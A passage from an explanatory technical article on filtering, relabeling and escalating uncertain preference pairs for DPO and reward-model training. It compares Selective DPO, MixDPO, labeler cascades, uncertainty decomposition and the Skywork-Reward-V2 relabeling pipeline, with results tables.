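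| Llama 3 8B | 54.8 | 48.8 | 53.5 | 51.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 44.4 | 43.7 | 57.0 | 54.7 |

All four assistants did worse at math after filtering, and Mistral's score fell by half. Gao and colleagues say this happened because the filter removed many of the math pairs and because the filtered Mistral often gave the right answer in a conversational style that the test marks as wrong. Keeping 60 percent of the pairs instead of 50 raised Mistral's score back to 28.6, so the additional pairs seem to have included much of what Mistral needed for the math test.

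The effect on truthfulness is less consistent. Three of the four assistants lost one to two points, and the fourth, Qwen, gained three. In Pang and colleagues' tests, Selective DPO scored 46.0 on TruthfulQA with Mistral, compared with 53.1 for ordinary DPO, but the two methods scored almost the same with Llama. They also cite *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) as showing that filtering out difficult pairs can hurt DPO on trustworthiness tasks, but they mention it in one sentence without figures, so it adds little evidence.

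### Small-gap pairs under a different loss

Pang and colleagues agree that close pairs can do harm under DPO, but think discarding them is a mistake. They measure a pair's difficulty by the gap between the quality scores that a language model gave its two responses. They divided UltraFeedback into three groups by this gap and trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. The smaller the gap, the worse the trained model did. Since the three samples were the same size, the amount of data can't explain the difference.

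Training on tied pairs gave mixed results. After DPO on 2,000 pairs whose two responses had identical scores, Llama's length-controlled win rate fell from 3.7 percent to between 2.7 and 2.9 percent, depending on whether both responses were good or both were poor. Mistral's rose from 2.4 percent to between 3.3 and 4.2 percent.

Their alternative, MixDPO, trains with DPO on the pairs with wider gaps first, then uses supervised fine-tuning on the rest. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the assistant to reproduce the preferred response and ignores the rejected one. By default, MixDPO uses it only for the 7,387 pairs with the smallest gaps, about an eighth of the data.

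| Assistant and method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 9.4% | 16.8% | 20.4% | 5.94 |
| Llama 3 8B, Selective DPO | 8.9% | 30.4% | 20.5% | 5.82 |
| Llama 3 8B, MixDPO | 14.4% | 36.7% | 16.6% | 6.17 |
| Mistral 7B, DPO | 5.1% | 4.7% | 10.0% | 5.14 |
| Mistral 7B, Selective DPO | 3.9% | 5.5% | 10.2% | 4.98 |
| Mistral 7B, MixDPO | 7.7% | 6.7% | 10.2% | 5.55 |

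MixDPO did best on most of these tests but lost to ordinary DPO on Arena-Hard with Llama. In the most relevant comparison, Pang and colleagues either fine-tuned on the small-gap pairs or stopped before them, keeping everything else the same. They report that fine-tuning on these pairs clearly raised Llama's length-controlled win rate and did not substantially reduce the ordinary win rate.

The result depends heavily on where the line is drawn:

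| Pairs that get fine-tuning instead of DPO | Length-controlled | Ordinary win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gap below 0.5 (about an eighth) | 14.4% | 36.7% |
| Gap below 1 (18,653 pairs) | 6.5% | 25.5% |
| Gap below 1.5 (30,653 pairs, about half) | 3.8% | 2.6% |

For comparison, Llama had a length-controlled rate of 3.7 percent before any preference training, and fine-tuning on the preferred responses of the whole dataset lowered the rate to 0.3 percent. Moving the pairs with gaps between 0.5 and 1 from DPO to fine-tuning lowered the rate by eight points, so those moderately close pairs were more useful as comparisons than as examples to imitate. The case for MixDPO therefore depends on the pairs with the smallest gaps, and even there it is fragile. When Pang and colleagues swapped the hardest tenth of the pairs with the next hardest, the rate fell from 14.4 to 8.7 percent.

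### What carries over from DPO to a reward model

Part of the harm from close pairs in these experiments is specific to DPO, because DPO computes its rewards from the assistant's own probabilities. Suppose training lowers the log probability of the preferred response by 2 and that of the rejected response by 5. The reward gap widens and the loss falls, but the assistant is now about seven times less likely to write the preferred response. Because the probabilities of all responses add up to one, the lost probability goes to other responses, which nobody has compared. Researchers use the term "likelihood displacement" for this fall in the preferred response's probability.

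Pang and colleagues connect the drop in both responses' probabilities to pairs with similar responses. When two responses share most of their words, raising the probability of one and lowering that of the other nearly cancel out, and the small remaining effect can make both less likely.

A separate reward model can't fail in this way. Its scores are not probabilities, so lowering the scores of both responses in a pair doesn't force any other response's score to rise. DPO experiments may therefore overstate how much close pairs hurt a reward model.

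Displacement may not be the main problem even in DPO. Pang and colleagues tried three modified losses designed to prevent it, and all had length-controlled win rates below 5 percent, compared with 9.4 percent for ordinary DPO. A filter that removes the pairs most likely to cause displacement reached 6.2 percent when it kept half the data and 8.1 percent when it kept 90 percent. Unless these methods were badly tuned, close pairs must also do harm in some other way. The likely causes are wrong labels and hard labels on ties, which also affect reward models.

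The benefit of MixDPO doesn't carry over directly either, because a standard reward model doesn't write responses and so can't be trained to imitate them. The nearest equivalent is a soft label, which also keeps the pair without training the model to widen the gap between the two responses indefinitely. Gao and colleagues likewise say they validated their principle only for DPO.

### Training a reward model on what it gets wrong

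*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* trains separate reward models and filters in the opposite direction, keeping the synthetic pairs that a baseline reward model ranks incorrectly or with low confidence. But it also keeps every original UltraFeedback pair.

Gemini 2.0 Flash generates the synthetic pairs. It first lists five qualities that matter in a good answer, such as factual accuracy, and then rewrites existing answers to improve or damage one quality at a time. The rewriting instruction determines the label, since an answer with deliberately damaged facts should lose to the original. Other pairs put two answers under an unrelated question and are labeled as ties, because neither answer is useful there and a longer or better formatted one deserves no extra reward. After filtering, the full training set is about 3.5 times its original size.

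The method raised the accuracy of a Bradley–Terry model built on Gemma 2 9B from 79.1 to 85.5 percent on RewardBench, averaged over three training runs, and from 69.3 to 84.1 percent on the benchmark's safety questions. On reWordBench, which alters the RewardBench texts in ways that shouldn't change the winner, accuracy rose from 61.5 to 69.8 percent, but on held-out UltraFeedback pairs it fell slightly, from 74.6 to 74.0 percent. A developer who tested only on pairs like the training data would have missed the improvement. On RewardBench's difficult chat questions, the method beat the plain model but scored 65.8 percent, below an earlier augmentation method's 69.2 percent.

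These gains come from the whole method, so they don't show how much the filter contributed. The effect of the ties is easier to assess because the researchers also trained a version without them, and every version with ties did better. The information formula predicts this result. Two answers paired with an unrelated question can differ greatly in length and style while the correct preference probability is exactly one half, so each tie is strong evidence that those features should add nothing to the reward.

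This filter suits the method because the labels come from how the pairs were made. If an AI labeler had assigned them, the filter would tend to select pairs that the labeler had mislabeled. But the researchers acknowledge that the rewriting is imperfect, since a model asked to damage only one quality may change others.

### Contested pairs that look clear

Low confidence is also a poor guide to where people disagree. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators disagreed on 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2, the two human-labeled datasets, not counting pairs on which people had only slight preferences. Before training their reward models, the researchers read samples of the disagreements and recorded the causes. The table lists the most common causes, and a pair can have more than one.

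| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Different styles of refusal | 20% | 0% |

Most of the disagreement came from differences in what annotators wanted, and only a minority involved an error that some of them had missed or judged less serious. More careful annotators would still disagree about how long an answer should be. A written principle that favors shorter answers could settle some of these cases, but a principle such as "choose the more helpful response" would not settle them.

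Zhang and colleagues found that a small reward gap did not reliably identify the pairs on which annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions. Their Bradley–Terry models had an AUROC between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing, and two much larger public reward models scored 0.40 and 0.49. A filter that drops pairs with small reward gaps would therefore leave most of these contested pairs in the data. A model that predicts a range of rewards for each response, instead of a single score, did somewhat better, with an AUROC of 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. It was no less accurate at choosing the preferred response.

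An AI labeler had the same problem. Zhang and colleagues gave it a general instruction to compare two responses and counted how often it named a winner instead of calling a tie:

| Pairs | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| People agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Most people called a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| People disagreed | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| People disagreed strongly | 76.0% | 65.0% |

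The labeler recognized many ties on MultiPref, but it picked a winner about as often when people strongly disagreed as when they agreed. On contested pairs where one response complied with a potentially harmful request and the other refused, it favored compliance, choosing the response that complied 68 percent of the time and the refusal 18 percent.

These results are from 2024, and the labeler followed a general instruction rather than a written principle. It might have favored refusals just as firmly if it had been told to choose the less harmful response. Either way, a confidence filter would keep the pair, and the reward model would learn one side of the dispute as if it were settled.

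### When a filter removes one kind of conflict

The opposite problem arises when a developer averages label probabilities over several principles. A labeler may give the first response a probability of 0.95 under a helpfulness principle and 0.05 under a harmlessness principle. The average is 0.50, so the filter drops the pair, although the labeler was confident both times. Such conflicts were common in the safety data that Buyl and colleagues studied, and this filter could remove many of those pairs.

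The remaining pairs would then mostly be ones where the principles agree or only one applies. The reward model would learn that helpful answers are good and harmful ones are bad, but not how much helpfulness to give up for a small reduction in risk. During reinforcement learning, the assistant would still receive questions about medication or home wiring, and the reward model would have to extrapolate to score its answers. The reward model may then favor needless refusals or risky advice, and a test set with the same pairs removed would not reveal either problem.

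A developer can check for this by counting removals separately for each principle and topic. Here is an invented example with 10,000 pairs:

| Principle | Topic | Pairs before filtering | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less harmful | Crime and weapons | 4,000 | 400 | 10% |
| Less harmful | Medicine | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |
| More helpful | Coding | 4,000 | 800 | 20% |
| More helpful | Medicine | 1,000 | 700 | 70% |

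The filter removes 25 percent of the data overall but 65 percent of the medical pairs, so the medical share of the training set falls from 20 percent to about 9 percent. When the labeler judges every pair under several principles, it also helps to count the pairs on which two principles favor different responses, because each principle may appear unaffected in a table like this one.

Zhang and colleagues' table of causes is this kind of count, but it classifies disagreements among people rather than pairs that a filter removed. Gao and colleagues give nine examples of their easy, medium and hard pairs but don't count the pairs by subject. A count by subject would have shown how many math pairs Selective DPO removed before Mistral's GSM8K score fell.

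A high removal rate is a reason to look at the removed pairs, but it doesn't prove that the filter is wrong. If the medical pairs are mostly two wordings of the same advice, removing them does little harm. Reading a random sample of 100 removed pairs from each group is usually enough to see whether near ties, conflicts between principles or pairs with a clear winner are most common. Removal rates are uncertain in small groups. With 50 pairs and a true removal rate of 40 percent, the standard error is about seven percentage points.

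The developer could also remove the same share of pairs from every group, which preserves the balance of topics. But this treats a group full of ties like a group full of difficult questions, and it still deletes the closest pairs in each group first. If those include the trade-offs, removing equal shares reduces their loss but doesn't prevent it.

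## Judging uncertain pairs again instead of discarding them

In a cascade, the developer passes uncertain pairs to a better judge instead of deleting them. A cheap labeler judges every pair, and the developer accepts its high-confidence verdicts. A stronger model judges the rest, and a person may judge any pairs that remain uncertain. The developer drops or soft-labels only the pairs that are still undecided, so a topic such as medicine loses fewer pairs than it would under a plain filter.

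### What a cascade costs

Suppose a cheap labeler costs $0.001 per pair, counting both orders, a strong one costs $0.03, and a person costs $1. A developer with 100,000 pairs escalates the least confident 20 percent to the strong labeler. If c₁ and c₂ are the two labelers' prices and e is the escalation rate, the average cost per pair is

c₁ + e × c₂ = $0.001 + 0.2 × $0.03 = $0.007

Suppose also that the cheap labeler is right on 94 percent of the pairs it is confident about and 65 percent of the rest, while the strong labeler is right on 95 percent of the first group and 85 percent of the second.

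| Treatment | Cost | Pairs kept | Correct labels | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap labeler, keep everything | $100 | 100,000 | 88,200 | 11,800 |
| Cheap labeler, drop the uncertain fifth | $100 | 80,000 | 75,200 | 4,800 |
| Cascade | $700 | 100,000 | 92,200 | 7,800 |
| Strong labeler on everything | $3,000 | 100,000 | 93,000 | 7,000 |

The cascade yields 4,000 more correct labels than keeping all the cheap ones, at 15 cents for each additional correct label. Using the strong labeler on every pair yields only 800 more than the cascade, at about $2.90 each. Sending just 2,000 of the escalated pairs to people would raise the total cost from $700 to $2,700, so it helps to know in advance which pairs a person could settle.

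The cascade never reviews the cheap labeler's 4,800 confident errors, which make up most of its wrong labels. A developer can estimate how common these confident errors are by also escalating a small random sample of the confident pairs.

### Where to set the threshold

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, built a cascade for preference pairs that ran from the small model Mistral 7B to GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4. To measure a model's confidence, they showed it several choices by one human annotator before asking for its verdict, did this for each of five annotators, and averaged the probabilities. They set the confidence thresholds on 500 human-labeled pairs, starting with the strictest and loosening them as long as a statistical upper bound on the error rate stayed within their target.

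On Reddit summaries, the cascade met its target of 90 percent agreement with people in 90.8 percent of 1,000 random splits of the data. It judged 55.7 percent of the pairs and left the rest undecided. The two cheaper models gave more than half of the verdicts. A cascade that accepted every verdict with a confidence of at least 0.9, as if the models were perfectly calibrated, judged more pairs but never met the target.

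In a more recent test, *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) used Jev, a commercial model that returns only a probability for each permitted answer. They accepted Jev's verdict when its confidence passed a threshold fixed in advance, and sent the other pairs to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 1,610 new pairs from RewardBench and JudgeBench, this cascade sent 31 percent to GPT-6 and cost 41 percent as much as using GPT-6 alone. The pairs sent to GPT-6 were presumably more expensive than average to judge. The cascade was also 0.9 points more accurate, a lead of only about 15 pairs. When a person checked disputed labels in a subset of the data, the corrections mostly favored GPT-6 over Jev, so it is safer to treat the cascade and GPT-6 alone as equally accurate.

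The saving depends on the data. On two new sets of questions with objectively correct answers, Jev alone trailed GPT-6 by 14 points. The cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy but had to escalate 74 percent of the pairs and saved only a quarter of the cost. Li and colleagues chose the escalation thresholds using 100 labeled examples from each set. They estimate that picking the threshold that looks best on about 100 examples carries a 45 percent risk of losing more than two points of accuracy. Allowing for sampling error cuts the risk to about 5 percent.

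Escalation helps most where the stronger model can work out an answer. Jev was about as accurate as GPT-6 on chat quality and refusals, but trailed it by 14 points on math and 28 on logic puzzles. Jev's confidence was also less reliable when the worse response was more elaborately written. At a probability of at least 0.9, it was wrong on 7.9 percent of these pairs, compared with 1.5 percent when the better response was more elaborate. A cascade that escalates only pairs below 0.9 would accept all of these errors.

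In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) are more skeptical about gains in accuracy. They had Jev and three inexpensive language models grade responses on individual written criteria rather than compare pairs. On Jev's most confident errors, the other models gave the same wrong answer 96 percent of the time, whereas independent errors would match about 50 percent of the time. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, cascades starting with Jev beat the best single model by at most 2.7 points. With more expensive models as the second stage, the gain was at most 1.7 points.

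In both studies, a cascade mainly saves money. A cascade can be more accurate than its stronger labeler only if the cheaper labeler is right on some accepted pairs that the stronger one would get wrong. There are few such pairs if both labelers make the same mistakes.

### Uncertainty in the pair and in the labeler

Statisticians call uncertainty aleatoric when the pair itself is ambiguous, like the near tie about Canberra, and epistemic when the labeler is unsure about a hard pair, like the ibuprofen question. A stronger labeler is worth using only for epistemic uncertainty, because it should return the same even split for the near tie.

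Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, tries to separate them. The method estimates how a pool of experts would divide on an item. It treats the AI labeler's prediction as worth a certain number of expert labels, called the trust, and adds any real expert labels the developer already has. A regression estimates the trust from features such as the item's similarity to items that already have labels.

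Suppose the labeler predicts an even split for two pairs, and its prediction counts as much as five labels. One pair has no expert labels, and the other has 20, split ten to ten. The table compares their uncertainty in nats, the unit of entropy based on natural logarithms.

| | No expert labels | 20 expert labels, split 10–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Total uncertainty | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Part that belongs to the pair | 0.60 | 0.67 |
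| Part that belongs to the labeler | 0.09 | 0.02 |

Both pairs have a label probability of 0.50 and the same total uncertainty, so a confidence threshold treats them alike. But the experts are already known to disagree on the second pair, so another label would teach the developer little. By the paper's formula for squared error, one more label helps about 19 times as much on the first pair.

Lail first tested the method on 500 imaginary three-sided dice whose true biases were known. The labeler, GPT-5.6 Terra, read descriptions of the dice that ranged from uninformative to precise and predicted how 100 rolls would fall. Up to ten actual rolls served as expert labels. The estimate of the labeler's ignorance correlated at 0.66 with the labeler's true error and only 0.08 with the true randomness of the dice. The estimate of randomness correlated at 0.45 with the true randomness and −0.12 with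 the labeler's error. The test favored the method because the regression's inputs included how informative each description was.

The labeler's stated confidence was useless for choosing what to escalate. It averaged 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information about the die, and 15 when the description was precise and the prediction almost perfect.

The second test used ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 3,113 items started with zero to ten of its human labels, and each rule chose a tenth of the items to receive more. The table shows how much closer the estimates came to the actual division of opinion, using the paper's error measure.

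| Rule for choosing items | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Highest estimated ignorance | 15.0 |
| Fewest existing labels | 14.3 |
| Value of one more label | 12.7 |
| Random | 8.3 |
| Highest total uncertainty | 8.2 |

Choosing items by ignorance removed 83 percent more error than choosing by total uncertainty, which did no better than chance. But picking the items with the fewest labels worked about as well. The regression had assigned nearly every prediction the same level of trust, so its ranking mostly followed the label counts. The 83 percent figure is also exploratory. Lail's planned main comparison tested choosing by the value of one more label, and the advantage over total uncertainty was inconclusive.

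A newly AI-labeled preference dataset usually has no human labels, so its pairs cannot be ranked by counting them. The method would help with such a dataset only if it could identify the topics the labeler knows poorly, which ChaosNLI did not test. A cheaper approach is to send a few hundred uncertain pairs from each topic to the stronger labeler or the experts and see on which topics they reach a clear verdict.

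The same labeler can also judge an uncertain pair again with more information. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, had a labeler check answers to factual questions, search the web when it was unsure, and abstain if it was still unsure. They used examples with known answers to set the thresholds for searching and abstaining, so as to limit the error rate among accepted verdicts. With that limit at 20 percent, search raised the share of answers Qwen3-8B could judge on one set of questions from 7 to 82 percent. But search made the labeler less certain in 14 to 29 percent of cases. These questions have right and wrong answers, so the results may not extend to preferences about tone or kindness.

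### Routing by unfamiliarity

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, also try to escalate only the uncertainty that another judge could remove. Their first stage is a small preference model that reads both responses together and estimates the reward gap. They trained it on 6,766 human-labeled pairs and added a final layer that measures how unfamiliar a new pair is. The uncertainty score is

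u = √(1 + λv)

where v is the variance of the model's estimate, which grows as the pair becomes less like the training data, and λ is a scaling factor. A small reward gap alone doesn't trigger escalation. If the model has seen many similar pairs and still predicts a near-even split, it keeps the pair. If the topic is unfamiliar, the pair goes to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

The table compares this with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

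| Test set | Share escalated | No escalation | Random pairs | Unfamiliar pairs | DeepSeek-R1 on all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 87.3% | 89.1% | 91.6% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 68.0% | 77.1% | 81.9% | 88.1% |

DeepSeek-R1 took longer on the unfamiliar pairs, so an equal number of calls did not mean equal time. On RewardBench, escalating the most unfamiliar 24 percent of pairs took about 540 seconds, as long as escalating a random 42.5 percent, and was still more accurate, at 90.6 percent against 89.1. But random selection is a weak baseline, and the comparison doesn't show that unfamiliarity is a better signal than a small reward gap.

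Xu and colleagues use this system while training the assistant, rather than to build a dataset for a reward model. For each prompt, the assistant writes four responses, the preference model or DeepSeek-R1 compares them, and the verdicts immediately determine the next update. If DeepSeek-R1 judges a pair tied, the estimated gap is zero, much as with a soft label of 0.5. The trained assistant won 29.8 percent of comparisons on Arena-Hard when 18 percent of pairs were escalated by unfamiliarity, 28.5 percent when a similar number were escalated at random, and 28.1 percent when none were. These differences are small. Xu and colleagues did not train the preference model on the new verdicts, but they suggest doing so as a next step.

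### Relabeling millions of pairs

*Skywork-Reward-V2* provides more direct evidence because it used repeated judging to build a training set for reward models. It started with 40 million pairs, mostly from public datasets, and kept 26 million. Many of the original labels came from language models.

In the first stage, people verified a small set of labels. The developers trained a reward model, found the verified pairs it predicted incorrectly or with low confidence, and retrieved similar unverified pairs. Several language models then relabeled the retrieved pairs, with examples of human verdicts on similar pairs in the prompt. The developers repeated this cycle eight times and gathered about a million pairs.

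In the second stage, the best reward model from the first stage checked the remaining pairs. If it gave the existing winner a probability above 0.5, the developers kept the pair without review. This rule requires only agreement, so a near tie at 0.52 passes. If the reward model disagreed with the label, the developers sent the pair to the language models. They also trained a "gold" reward model on human-verified pairs only. Under a further consistency rule, they kept a pair if its original label matched the gold model's preference and that of either the language models or the best reward model. About 5 million pairs passed this check without new labels.

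The next table shows average reward-model scores after eight cycles of the first stage in an early version of the project. "Corrected" means the developers also added the rejected pairs with their labels reversed.

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original labels | 72.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 79.0 |
| Filtered and corrected with human guidance | 83.0 |
| Filtered by language models and reward model only | 74.2 |
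| Filtered and corrected by language models and reward model only | 74.5 |

The comparison didn't include a random subset of equal size, but quantity probably doesn't explain the gain, since adding 12 million uncurated pairs produced almost no improvement. Most of the gain comes from human guidance. In a separate test of a single cycle, filtering by language models alone raised the score by 0.1 points, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-labeled pairs added 0.9 points compared with having them judge without those examples.

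The people's labels also helped more when they had notes and tools. When they saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels improved the reward model by 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when they had notes on what to look for in each pair, and to 3.2 when they could also use search engines, run code and consult other models. A developer who escalates a drug-safety pair to a person without medical training or reference material may therefore gain little.

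Reversing labels worked here because the pipeline usually picked the right ones. In a sample, people agreed with 92 percent of the reversals that the best and gold reward models chose together, but with only 60 percent of those that two older public reward models chose. At 60 percent, two of every five reversals create a wrong label, so dropping the pair is safer.

### When the principle is silent

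If a principle doesn't determine which response is better, no labeler can find the answer in it. In the order-driven pair, "choose the kinder response" doesn't settle whether to tell a friend about her husband's affair soon or give him a week to tell her himself. A stronger labeler might reason at length and put 0.95 on telling her soon, in both orders. That would look like a successful escalation, but if the developer has never decided what kindness requires here, the 0.95 reflects the labeler's own view. The reward model would then learn that view as if the principle had settled the question.

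This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but Rao and Callison-Burch observed something related. On most of their graded criteria, the models agreed with one another more than with the human raters, and nearly all the models gave lower grades than people did. The raters may have followed conventions that the written criteria left out. Using more expensive models didn't solve the problem.

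Before revising the principle, the developer can ask several people to apply it separately to a sample of the undecided pairs and explain their choices. If they prefer the same responses, the labeler lacked knowledge or skill, and the people's choices can serve as labels. If they interpret the principle the same way but find the responses equally good, a soft label near 0.5 fits. If they choose differently because they interpret the principle differently, the developer has to decide which interpretation is right, revise the principle to say so, and judge every affected pair again, including those on which the labeler was already confident.
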